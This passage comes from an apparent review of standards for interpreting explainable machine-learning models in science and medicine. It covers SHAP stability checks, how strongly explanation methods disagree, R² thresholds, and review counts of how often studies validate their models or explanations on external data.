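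Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, say researchers should interpret a medical model only after checking its calibration and clinical usefulness. Researchers should then repeat the SHAP analysis on, for example, 1,000 resamples to see whether the ranking of inputs holds. Zhang and colleagues would also reject a model if its explanation depends mainly on inputs without a plausible mechanism. That may be sensible for a hospital tool, but in research it would rule out unexpected discoveries. Their own example, a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care with an AUC of 0.745, shows how easily a model can be released before it is fully validated. Its developers had already put a risk calculator online, although Zhang and colleagues say the model still needs external validation, among other things.

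Zhou and colleagues propose a stricter stopping rule, that researchers should apply at least three explanation methods and stop if these disagree strongly or do no better than random scores. In their tests of five methods on models that predict where proteins bind to DNA, the average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. But methods can disagree because they measure different things, as SHAP and permutation importance did for the pupil with many absences, so strong disagreement is a reason to investigate rather than proof that every method is wrong.

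The same tests show why it can be hard to tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. For two of the five proteins, the highlighted stretches of DNA almost never overlapped the known binding sites. Both proteins bind in regions with an unusual chemical composition, and a model may have learned to recognise that composition instead of the binding site. If so, an explanation that missed the site could still be faithful to the model.

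Sanchez and Yu set the most demanding standard, which has five tiers. The first requires accuracy and faithfulness, and the last requires a prospective test of what the explanation suggests. The middle three require expert review (preferably blinded and with some meaningless results mixed in), stable and unambiguous output, and trials on dozens of data sets. They grade four methods, all of which Yu helped to develop, and none gets full marks on every tier. On the last tier, the evidence for the highest-rated method includes 16 of 20 interactions found in fruit-fly data that matched experiments already in the literature. This is weaker than a prospective test because the experiments came before the prediction.

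### Why no accuracy threshold fits every field

None of these standards sets an R² or AUC above which a scientist may interpret a model, and the wheat study shows why such a threshold would not work. The model's average prediction varies with spring wetness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 tonnes across fields. If wetness had no relation to average yield, the model's averages would have a root mean square error of at least 0.6 tonnes, and its excess error would be at least 0.6², or 0.36. An excess error below 0.36 would therefore show that some relation exists. The agronomist could only establish that the excess error was at most 0.4, so she needed the new harvest.

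The R² that corresponds to an excess error of 0.36 depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 0.5, the total error has to be below 0.86, so R² has to be above 57%. With a noise variance of 1.5, an R² of 7% would support the same claim. To detect a relation half as strong, the excess error would have to be below 0.09 instead of 0.36.

One model in fertility research looks useful despite a low R². *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Kritsotaki, Diamantidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 19,082 women at 11 clinics that predicted the number of mature eggs from the sizes of the follicles in which they grow. The R² was only 0.35, and adding basic clinical data hardly improved it. The explanation pointed to follicles of about 13 to 18 mm. Women with more follicles in that range also had more live births, but this association came from the same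 study, so it is not independent confirmation. An R² cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded the result despite this association and the large sample. Kritsotaki and colleagues caution that explanations "do not compensate for methodological weakness".

The heart study that Sanchez and Yu describe had a stronger test. Its model predicted the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber from genetic variants, which carry little information about that mass, and was only slightly more accurate than its competitors. Yet laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions it suggested. With only five tested, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 28% to 99%. It would also help to know how often randomly chosen genes pass the same experiments. Still, judging the model by accuracy alone might have prevented these experiments.

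### How often researchers validate a model they explain

Several reviews have counted how many explained models were tested on outside data. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found such a test in 2 of 61 studies, and *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment* found none. These reviews do not record whether the test came before the explanation.

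Tests of the explanations themselves are also uncommon. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* covered 30 studies. Six checked their explanations on external data, ten only compared them with earlier literature, and 12 presented them with neither quantitative analysis nor a comparison. Of the 59 studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, 22 used an explanation method such as SHAP, but only one tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos (2026) found that 193 of 371 studies had validated their explanations in some way. More than half of the 193 relied on expert or user opinion, and ten used quantitative measures.

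The largest count is by Zhou and colleagues, who used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers and checked 100 of them by hand, with 98% agreement. Of the papers, 86% used a single explanation method and 2.81% included a laboratory test of the result. In nearly half, the researchers judged their explanations by eye, and most papers presented only one to three successful examples.

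Outside validation is more common in reviews of medical prediction in general. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found it in 15 of 45 studies, and *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* found it in 6 of 23. Internal scores alone could not have shown which models would hold up on new patients. One bleeding model's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.63 on patients from other countries, and a model in the sepsis review fell from 0.78 to 0.60. Others held up, including one that scored 0.73 on its original patients and 0.76 on later ones.

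Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues read 80 studies on antibiotic resistance in full and found that 45% included external validation. That is an upper limit for the field, because they deliberately favoured validated studies when choosing which to read. All 80 studies reported how well the model separated the outcomes, but only 23% assessed calibration. In 8.8% of the 80, the researchers called a random split of a single data set "external validation".
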